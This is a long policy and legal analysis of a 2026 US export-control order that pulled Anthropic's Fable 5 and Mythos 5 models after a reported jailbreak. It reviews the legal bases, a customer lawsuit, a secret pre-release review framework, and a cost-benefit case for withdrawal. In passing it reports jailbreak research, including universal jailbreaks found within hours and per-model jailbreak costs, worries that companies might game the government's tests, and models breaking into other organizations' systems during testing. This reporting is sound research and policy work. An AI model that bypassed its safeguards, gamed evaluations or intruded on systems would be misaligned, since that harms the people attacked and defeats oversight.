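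I wouldn't put too much weight on this. Courts are wary of reading meaning into bills that Congress has not passed, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle a doubt rather than to create a new power. The bill's supporters were also thinking mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips, not about chatbots. Two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26 out of the same concern, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The advisory opinions are better evidence because Commerce wrote them.

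The Remote Access Security Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists Senate passage as pending. Commerce has meanwhile addressed chips through regulation. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses its November 2026 rule on China's remote access to advanced computing.

### How far could the order reach?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an export control on a hosted model might cover. They affect very different groups of people.

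| What the control covers | Who needs a license | Who can carry on as before |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic, before foreign employees handle the weights or anyone abroad receives a copy | Ordinary users everywhere |
| Dangerous outputs | Anthropic, before a foreign user receives something like working attack code | Foreign users doing harmless work, if the filters are good enough |
| All use of the running model | Anthropic, before any foreign person uses the model for anything | On paper, Americans and green-card holders in the United States; in practice, nobody |

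A control on weights has the firmest legal basis but would do almost nothing about the problem officials described. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards by typing prompts, which a control on weights wouldn't prevent. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that these might include the people needed to fix the safeguards.

A control on dangerous outputs fits the stated worry much better. It can justify a complete ban on foreign use only as a precaution, on the theory that Anthropic's filters are too unreliable to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. The legal question therefore depends partly on the facts about the bypass, and the public evidence about them favors Anthropic.

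The June order covered all use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover "mere usage".

### Can a rule about spies cover every foreigner?

Even if using Fable counts as an export, Commerce still has to explain why a rule about military intelligence in ten countries lets it require a license for civilian use in other countries, such as by a dentist in Portugal.

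There is a serious argument that it can. Russian military intelligence is unlikely to open an account under its own name, but an officer could use a front company in Germany or borrow a login from a student in Canada. Section 744.22(b) addresses this by covering "diversion" and services "wherever located". If Anthropic can't tell who its foreign users are, any of them might be a front. Mayer Brown, otherwise skeptical of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for seeing an unacceptable risk.

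*Harvard Law Review* objects that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. This omission matters less because Commerce can also rely on the risk that an item will reach a military intelligence *service*. It then doesn't need to show that the service would put Fable to a military-intelligence "end use", which the rule defines narrowly as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items.

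The bigger difficulty is that the rule lets Commerce require a license for "specific exports", and an order covering every export to everyone abroad is not very specific. Just Security explains that Commerce normally uses is-informed letters for sales to particular customers, such as Chinese firms that may be involved in weapons programs. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreign person regardless of country.

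The rest of section 744.22 also suggests that its drafters had a much smaller group in mind. Officials review license applications under the section with a "presumption of denial", which makes sense for a customer that may be a front for Russian military intelligence but very little sense for a Portuguese dentist or Anthropic's own Canadian engineers.

Nationality is also not a very good indicator of the risk. An American could pass access to a Russian officer as easily as a Canadian could, yet on paper the order did not restrict Americans in the United States. Requiring Anthropic to verify its customers' identities would have addressed the risk of diversion more directly.

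Section 4817 looks like a more promising basis for a worldwide control, because it has no list of hostile countries. But when the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, he "shall take into account" which countries already face US export restrictions, along with the likely uses and users. Treating Canada and Russia identically is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

### Did Commerce skip a step?

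Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no other agency had needed to review the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but for is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", S&P Global reported.

He seems to be right about section 744.22(b), because nothing in its text requires BIS to consult another agency before informing a company that it needs a license. His answer is much less convincing for section 4817.

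Four House members, two from each party, had raised this problem on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public, which they believed section 4817(b)(2)(B) required. They cited the wrong paragraph, the one that contains the instruction to consider countries and users. Section 4817(b)(2)(A) mentions coordination with other departments when the Secretary sets the level of control, but only "as appropriate", which leaves him a lot of discretion.

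Subsection (a) requires a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging technologies. The process must "include a notice and comment period", in which the public can respond before a decision. It must also take account of what other countries are developing and whether a control would limit the technology's spread. Considering those questions would have been useful in June, when Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model could find the same software flaws as Fable.

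Section 4817(b)(1) then allows controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The natural reading is that a technology must be identified before it can be controlled. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), published when the law was a month old, read it that way and said the law effectively required an "interagency, regular order process". Commerce began such a process that November by asking for public comment on 14 broad categories of technology, including artificial intelligence, as Ambrose (2018) reported. But Commerce was asking the public how to identify emerging technologies. It did not identify Claude Mythos 5 as one, and nobody in the administration has publicly pointed to a later finding that did.

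I think "interim" is better read as referring to the period after the government has identified a technology and before it has written a permanent rule, because that reading gives effect to every word of the sentence. The word alone could just as easily refer to emergencies. A defender of the order would prefer that reading, arguing that if Commerce had to wait for public comments before sending a letter, the letter would arrive months after the danger. This is a fair point about policy, and it has some support in the text, since Congress specifically mentioned informing individual companies.

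The lawmakers also asked about section 4813(a)(15), a more general power to notify individual companies that they need a license. It doesn't depend on identifying an emerging technology, so it might have been a safer legal basis than section 4817. But it applies only to exports, and using it would not have made remote use an export.

Commerce could also have acted fairly quickly in public. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 category, a temporary place on the control list for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. A published entry there could have described the dangerous abilities and applied to every company whose models had them.

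### The lawsuit that ended early

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It used Fable 5 to build and run the software, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, DC (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

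Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how people challenge them in court. Legion also raised the informational-materials exemption in its complaint.

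Legion first had to show standing, which means a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court could fix. The letter went to Anthropic, so the government could have argued that Legion's real complaint was with its supplier. Legion had a good answer to this. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and its Canadian developers were foreign persons whom the order covered. They would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality. An American customer with only American staff would have had a harder time showing standing, because the government could have blamed its loss on Anthropic's inability to tell foreign users from American ones.

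Anthropic had the clearest standing to sue, but it was not a party to Legion's lawsuit. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and needed Commerce's cooperation to get its models back on the market. Asked about the lawsuit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

After Commerce lifted the order on June 30, Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports the view of Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, that the real question was whether an agency may "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". No judge had answered that question. Legion could have argued that the dispute was not over because Lutnick had reserved the power to bring the controls back, and courts sometimes hear cases about short-lived government actions that are likely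 to recur. But that argument would have been expensive to pursue for a small software company whose product was already working again.

### What a court could have done

Even a quick lawsuit would have faced a serious obstacle. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts most of Commerce's actions under its export control powers from the APA's rules on public rulemaking and judicial review. A company challenging an export control therefore mostly can't ask a judge to strike it down as arbitrary, unsupported by the evidence or contrary to law, as someone suing an agency normally can. This made Legion's APA claim weak from the start.

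This exemption is also why Commerce can usually send is-informed letters without asking for public comment. It doesn't remove the notice requirement in section 4817, which comes from ECRA rather than the APA, but it makes that requirement harder to enforce.

Two kinds of claim remain. A company can argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or punishing a critic, or that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning plainly outside the powers Congress gave it. *Ultra vires* claims rarely work, and the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

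Legion's best argument would probably have been that remote use isn't an export, since the provisions Lutnick cited let Commerce license only exports, reexports and transfers. The government would have replied that the 2014 opinion left room for exports of technology from the cloud, and that any mistake was arguable rather than plain. I would guess the government had somewhat better odds in court than its legal arguments deserved.

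Judges also tend to defer to the executive branch on national security facts, within limits. In Anthropic's separate lawsuit over its Pentagon blacklisting, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the government's actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Nobody outside the government has seen the full record behind the June order, because no case got far enough for a judge to demand it.

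### Living without a ruling

Commerce has not given up its reading of the law. Lutnick told Anthropic in a June 30 letter that a license was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The phrase implies that the earlier requirement was valid.

The Department has also left its old cloud opinions in place, so companies now have conflicting guidance. A lawyer whose client sells an AI coding tool to customers in Germany can cite three published opinions suggesting that the client doesn't need a license and one private letter suggesting that it does. Mayer Brown warns that the letter's reasoning could extend to any cloud product with AI in it, especially security tools that look for software flaws.

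Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that a series of decisions like this can "begin to function like a rule" before anyone has written the rule down. Without a court ruling, that can happen even if the first decision was unlawful. Almost any company that gets the next letter would shut off its model at once rather than risk criminal penalties to test an argument that no judge has accepted.

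## Has a single order become a standing system of permission?

It largely has for a handful of American companies. By autumn 2026, federal officials were approving which organizations got early access to the most capable closed models, and OpenAI had delayed one public launch at their request. No law required companies to ask permission, but officials had said publicly that they could use export controls on companies that didn't cooperate, and every company knew what had happened to Anthropic.

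### What the executive order provides

The system's official basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the June 12 order. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

A classified test measures AI models' hacking abilities, and a model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered. A voluntary framework lets developers find out whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

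The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A company that follows every step therefore waits twice before releasing a model to the public, first while the government has it and then while only the partners do.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some administration officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A fight inside the administration over how mandatory the oversight should be delayed the order for weeks, and the order's text favored the opponents of licensing.

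Their victory was narrower than it looked. The disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that an agency already has by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. It also says that the executive order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company couldn't sue to make officials keep the program voluntary.

The text also has no provision for what happens on day 30 if officials dislike what they have found. It gives them access to a model but no power to approve or reject it. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the arrangement "could harden into de facto compliance expectations" anyway, which happened about three weeks later.

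### GPT-5.6 waits 13 days

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in late June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them on June 24 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the release. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the models first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

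OpenAI agreed and announced a limited preview on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It held back the whole series, including Luna, the fast and cheap version. In the same post, it objected to making such a process "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wide release within weeks.

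On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 broadly the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the June order, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's own results give some support to that comparison. On one test of exploiting software flaws, its top model was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. So officials had a reason to look closely that was unrelated to wanting more control.

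Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a post on X and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the request clearly changed what the company did. Its reasons for agreeing are less clear. It probably agreed partly because of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, partly because it wanted good relations with Washington, and partly because it thought the request was reasonable.

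### Who chooses the first users

Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users. OpenAI's own statement that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government" makes the arrangement sound like a courtesy.

On July 17, CNBC reported that government control over early access had become the general practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided which organizations could join their early-access programs, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's sources as saying that officials were now making those decisions. Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC, described a new government program called Gold Eagle, under which a company would need Washington's approval before bringing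 partners into a launch. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

The government inadvertently provided the best evidence on this question on October 30, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had to list the records it was withholding in a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 records are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17 that identify the trusted partners "cleared" for pre-release access to a covered model. The government justified withholding them by saying that the names came from confidential customer lists the companies had submitted.

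Companies sent in names, and officials replied with the ones they had cleared. This process began the day before OpenAI's preview, more than a month before the framework was ready, and was still going on in mid-September. That makes it difficult to dismiss the government's handling of GPT-5.6 as a one-time emergency measure.

The White House's answer could still be true in a limited sense. A company may be free to stay out of the program, while officials control who gets early access to the models of any company that joins. The messages concern only early access and don't show that officials decide when a model goes on sale to the public.

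Gold Eagle's exact role is unclear. Bot Mutiny calls it a clearinghouse, which suggests that it is the body the executive order created to coordinate the search for software flaws. That job is rather different from choosing a company's customers. The government's list contained no record described as Gold Eagle's terms of participation.

### Secret rules

Officials finished the framework on time. The version on the government's list is seven pages long and dated July 31. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials went through it on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Those who were not at the meeting have had to rely on leaks to learn about the framework.

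According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for sale. This makes the review more informative, but it also means that any delay comes when it is most expensive.

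Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, but the August text explicitly exempts open models from restrictions after release.

The government has kept the seven-page framework secret. An official told The Next Web that it wasn't classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It is reasonable to hide the test questions. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), warned that companies might "game" the tests, which would be easier if they had seen the questions. That risk doesn't explain why a developer can't read how long a review lasts or who makes the decision.

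The secrecy may weaken the program. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms that weren't briefed wouldn't volunteer for a review whose terms they didn't know.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the records in August and sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government quickly produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then reached an agreement about the key documents. The October 30 letter withheld all of them anyway, The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

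The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some of it since.

Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. The only such record the government cited in the list was a May 24 draft of an executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version.

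### Threats to use the power again

A secret framework with no penalties would be easy to ignore. Two officials have suggested where penalties might come from.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, defended the June order at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next company to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway in the executive order, according to S&P Global. His answer linked the voluntary program to BIS's power to restrict the models of companies that skip it.

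Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in October. Trump had just made him a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI, with responsibility for the government's relations with AI companies. When an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were and also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue" and gave Anthropic as the example, saying it had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarized his remarks as a vow to use such tools on companies that don't cooperate.

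Michael can't send an export control letter himself, because that power belongs to the Commerce Department. His remarks are also somewhat ambiguous. "A real issue" might mean a dangerous flaw, in which case the threat is about safety. But the question was about keeping companies in line, which could cover almost anything.

The task force had held its first full meeting the day before the interview. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Two weeks earlier, executives of the major AI companies had signed another voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

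### Should a company release without asking?

Consider an American company that has finished a strong closed model and would rather not wait for the government.

1. It needs to know whether the model is covered. The threshold is classified, so the only way to find out is to ask, as *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues. Once the company has asked, officials know that the model exists.
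2. If the model is covered, the company can submit it and lose up to 30 days, plus however long the trusted-partner stage lasts. In return, it learns about officials' worries before it has any customers to disappoint.
3. Or it can release the model at once. If officials do nothing, it gains several weeks on any rival that waited.
4. If officials object, they can send a letter that takes effect immediately. The company has to switch off the model or risk criminal penalties, and it has little hope of quick help from a court.

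Suppose, for illustration, that a review delays a release by 30 days, and that a day of forced shutdown hurts the company three times as much as a day of delay, because customers have built products on the model and some leave for good. A shutdown as long as June's, about 18 days, would then be as bad as 54 days of delay. The company should release without asking for a review if it thinks the chance of a shutdown order is below 30/54, or about 56%.

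The threat looks surprisingly weak on those numbers, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If asking takes only 13 days, the length of OpenAI's preview, the company should ask whenever the chance of an order is above 24%. If it fears a 90-day shutdown, even a 30-day review is worthwhile when that chance is above 11%. The June order had no end date, so nobody could have known at the start that it would last only 18 days.

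A large company also has more at stake than one model, because it will want to release another in a few months and may have government contracts or need other favors from Washington. Anthropic has even less freedom because of the commitments it made to get its models back. Asking first is probably sensible for these companies, even if they think a second order is unlikely. A small firm that wasn't invited to the briefing and isn't sure its model is covered might reasonably release it without asking.

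### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that a standing system of permission now exists. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because officials set the standards a model must meet, decide who gets it early, and determine when the public can have it. Still, he accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with safeguards.

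Conner (2026) repeats the licensing claim in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, so the two articles don't independently confirm each other. But critics on the right say much the same. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Conner overstates his case when he calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the executive order's promise not to create a licensing requirement. The promise covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department acted under a different law. The June order therefore didn't break the text of the promise, though it may have broken its spirit.

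The administration argues that participation is voluntary and that it intervened because of what particular models could do. It can also point out that the framework exempts open models and appears to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. An ordinary licensing law, by contrast, would apply to everyone who makes the product.

Critics are mostly right that officials control early access. The government's own list has partners marked as "cleared", as a licensing office would do, and the practice went on for months. The evidence that officials also control public release is weaker. It consists of one delayed launch, Anthropic's promises, and Kessler's remark. Lutnick did approve Fable 5's return, but that ended a formal export restriction and wasn't a routine review. Nobody has shown that officials have refused permission for a launch under the framework.

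The arrangement is harsher than formal licensing in one respect, because a developer may not even know whether it is supposed to apply. A company applying for an ordinary license, by contrast, can usually read the criteria, and often gets written reasons and an appeal if refused.

### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence that the program is voluntary would be a company releasing a covered model without a review, or against officials' advice, and suffering no consequences. The evidence of licensing would be equally clear if the government sent a company an export control letter only because it had skipped the review, or if a company abandoned a launch because officials said no.

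Neither side can cite such a case, and the secrecy would make one hard to recognize. Outsiders don't know which models are covered or which the government has reviewed. If a powerful model appeared without a testing announcement, they couldn't tell whether its developer had defied the government or quietly obtained its consent. Seeing the seven-page framework would help a great deal, especially if it covers what happens when a developer declines to take part or officials want more than 30 days.

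As of early December 2026, nobody has reported a second export control order against an AI model, and the latest known public threat to issue one came in Michael's October interview. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. These incidents were arguably more alarming than the bypass that led to the June order, yet no report links them to a new export restriction. That is some evidence that officials don't treat withdrawal as a routine punishment, although the incidents happened in tests, where withdrawing a product might not have been the obvious remedy.

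The lack of a second known order does not rule out a standing system of permission. Letters of this kind are private, and the public learned of the June order because two widely used models disappeared. A letter that delayed a launch or restricted a few foreign customers could stay secret. And if companies now ask the government before they release a model, it has no need to send another order.

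## Does withdrawing a model make people safer?

Withdrawing a model makes people safer if it stops attackers from doing serious harm that they couldn't do with another model. The bypass that prompted the June order probably didn't enable such harm. The risk of undiscovered bypasses gave officials a better argument, but they weakened it by also taking Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to repair software.

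### The case for the power

If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, though they may never have dealt with the developer. The developer collects a subscription fee and usually pays little toward the damage. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulating a product's safety. With AI, the harm could be very large. Herrera and Nolan report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos largely because attackers might use the model against the global financial system.

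A developer also loses money every day its model is off the market. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and competing with OpenAI and Google when officials asked it to pull Fable 5. It may well have been right that Amazon's bypass was minor, but it would have had a financial motive to think so even if the bypass was serious.

Some dangers appear only after a model is released. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A model could therefore pass every test at launch and become dangerous months later without changing.

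Governments may also know things they can't share. An intelligence agency might discover that a foreign service has opened accounts through a front company, and explaining how it knows could expose its source. The worry is realistic, since in April unauthorized people used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But secrecy also makes a weak case hard to challenge. The government had also given up one of its own sources of information. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that in January 2025 President Trump scrapped a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

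Anthropic's chief executive had argued much of this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* two days before the order. Amodei wrote that he used to favor rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, because lawmakers in 2023 and 2024 would probably have regulated the wrong things. He changed his mind because of Mythos Preview. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. If a model falls short, he says, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

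Amodei was asking for limits on his own company, which makes his support for the power more credible than a competitor's would be. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and acknowledged that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs. Supporting a power to withdraw models in his essay didn't commit him to welcoming the June order, so critics who found his protest hypocritical were a bit unfair.

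### Planes, drugs and cars

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Governments can already act against all three after they go on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. US health officials can withdraw a drug's approval, normally after offering the manufacturer a hearing, but can suspend approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard. The road-safety regulator can order a carmaker to repair a defect for free, and most owners keep driving until the repair.

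These examples show that governments can withdraw popular products without destroying the industries that make them. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways.

The most important difference between grounding a plane and withdrawing a model is what people do next. Passengers switch to a safer plane, but an attacker switches to another model, and the victim is no better off if that one works just as well. A faulty plane is dangerous even if nobody intends harm, whereas most of the harm at issue in June required someone who was trying to cause it and would look for another way.

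Engineers can also usually repair an aircraft defect and return the plane to service, but nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. A regulator that kept models off the market until their makers fixed this defect would be keeping them off indefinitely.

The other problem is that the dangerous ability is often the useful one. Programmers and criminal hackers both need a model that can find software flaws. Drugs are the closest match, since strong painkillers also have good and bad uses. To manage this, doctors prescribe them to particular patients, and Anthropic's original plan to limit Mythos 5 to vetted organizations was rather like a prescription.

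Amodei doesn't expect his comparison to last. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials, which would call for stricter controls. He is especially worried about biological weapons, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be much greater. The argument for acting before anyone gets hurt is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

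### A simple formula

A rough formula makes it easier to see what the two sides were disagreeing about:

**net benefit = p × h × (1 − s) − d**

- p is the chance that someone seriously misuses the model during the period when it would otherwise be off the market.
- h is the harm if that happens.
- s is the share of that harm that attackers could do with other available models.
- d is the loss to defenders and other users from not having the model.

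The numbers below are illustrative, and the units could be millions of dollars or anything else that measures harm.

| Assumption | p | h | s | d | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models can do most of the harm | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 5 | −3 |
| Other models can do half of it | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | +5 |
| Other models can do half of it, but misuse is much rarer | 0.004 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5 | −3 |
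| Other models can do most of it, but the harm is ten times as large | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 5 | +15 |

In the first row, the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, but attackers could do 90% of it even after the model is withdrawn. Withdrawal therefore prevents a loss of 2 and causes a loss of 5. In the second row, it prevents a loss of 10 and again causes a loss of 5. With these values of p, h and d, withdrawal is worthwhile whenever s is below 0.75.

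The last row shows the best argument for caution, which is that withdrawal can be worthwhile if a disaster would be bad enough, even when attackers can get most of what they need from other models. But someone can justify almost any order by imagining a large enough h, so officials who rely on this argument should explain what the disaster is and how the model would help cause it.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that withdrawal stops all misuse of the model, which is optimistic, and it treats s as fixed, although s rises as competitors catch up. Nobody knows the true values for June, but people can estimate s by giving other models the same tasks. The first criterion of Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, as given in its June 30 post, is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, which is close to measuring 1 − s.

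### Two sides, two bypasses

Anthropic and its defenders mostly discussed the bypass in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's comparison tests, weaker models could do the same things, which puts s close to 1. The first part of the formula is then close to zero, so withdrawal does harm with almost no benefit to offset it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week.

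Officials also worried about what the next bypass might unlock. David Sacks described the jailbreak as a breach in the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities, and Rozenshtein quotes him as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". That seems to exaggerate what Amazon found, but it is harder to dismiss as a description of what somebody might find later.

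The difference between the two is large. Alex Stamos told Axios that the ability that alarmed the White House was writing a "proof of concept", code showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security teams write such code to understand what they need to fix. Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack that runs by itself. If a bypass let every Fable 5 user build such attacks, s would be much lower and h much higher.

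So p, the chance of serious misuse, depends largely on how likely such a bypass was. Test results from before the order support the officials' position. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which CNAS also cites, the institute jailbroke that model within hours in simple exchanges and within days in longer, multi-step tasks. CNAS doesn't report how dangerous the results were, and Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

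Later tests look better for Anthropic. In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as ones that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field, and $24 for hacking alone.

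These results are from after Anthropic added its new filter, and they don't measure how good each model is at hacking. A jailbroken Grok may be much less useful to an attacker than a jailbroken Fable. A foreign intelligence service could also easily afford $14,000, and could hire people who are better at jailbreaking than an automated toolkit. But the results suggest that the government had withdrawn one of the better-guarded models on the market. An official had told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed the bar set by Mythos. That reasoning is based only on how much harm a model could do, not on how easily someone could bypass its safeguards.

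The formula also gives different results for the two withdrawn models. Fable 5 had a huge number of unvetted users but strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards, so bypassing them hardly mattered, and the danger was that a vetted organization would misuse the model or give someone else access. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three competing explanations for the order: the jailbreak, a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The jailbreak is a reason to withdraw Fable 5, while the company's access is a reason to remove that company from the list of Mythos users.

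### What defenders lost

The security experts' open letter, organized by Stamos and published at freefable.org, had more than 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday, June 14, and nearly 150 by that Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software security firm Veracode, Joe Levy, the chief executive of Sophos, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. Katie Moussouris and the security group AI Village, which helped write the letter, confirmed on their own websites that they had signed. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village accepted that countries have a right to regulate their companies, so signing didn't mean opposing all government control.

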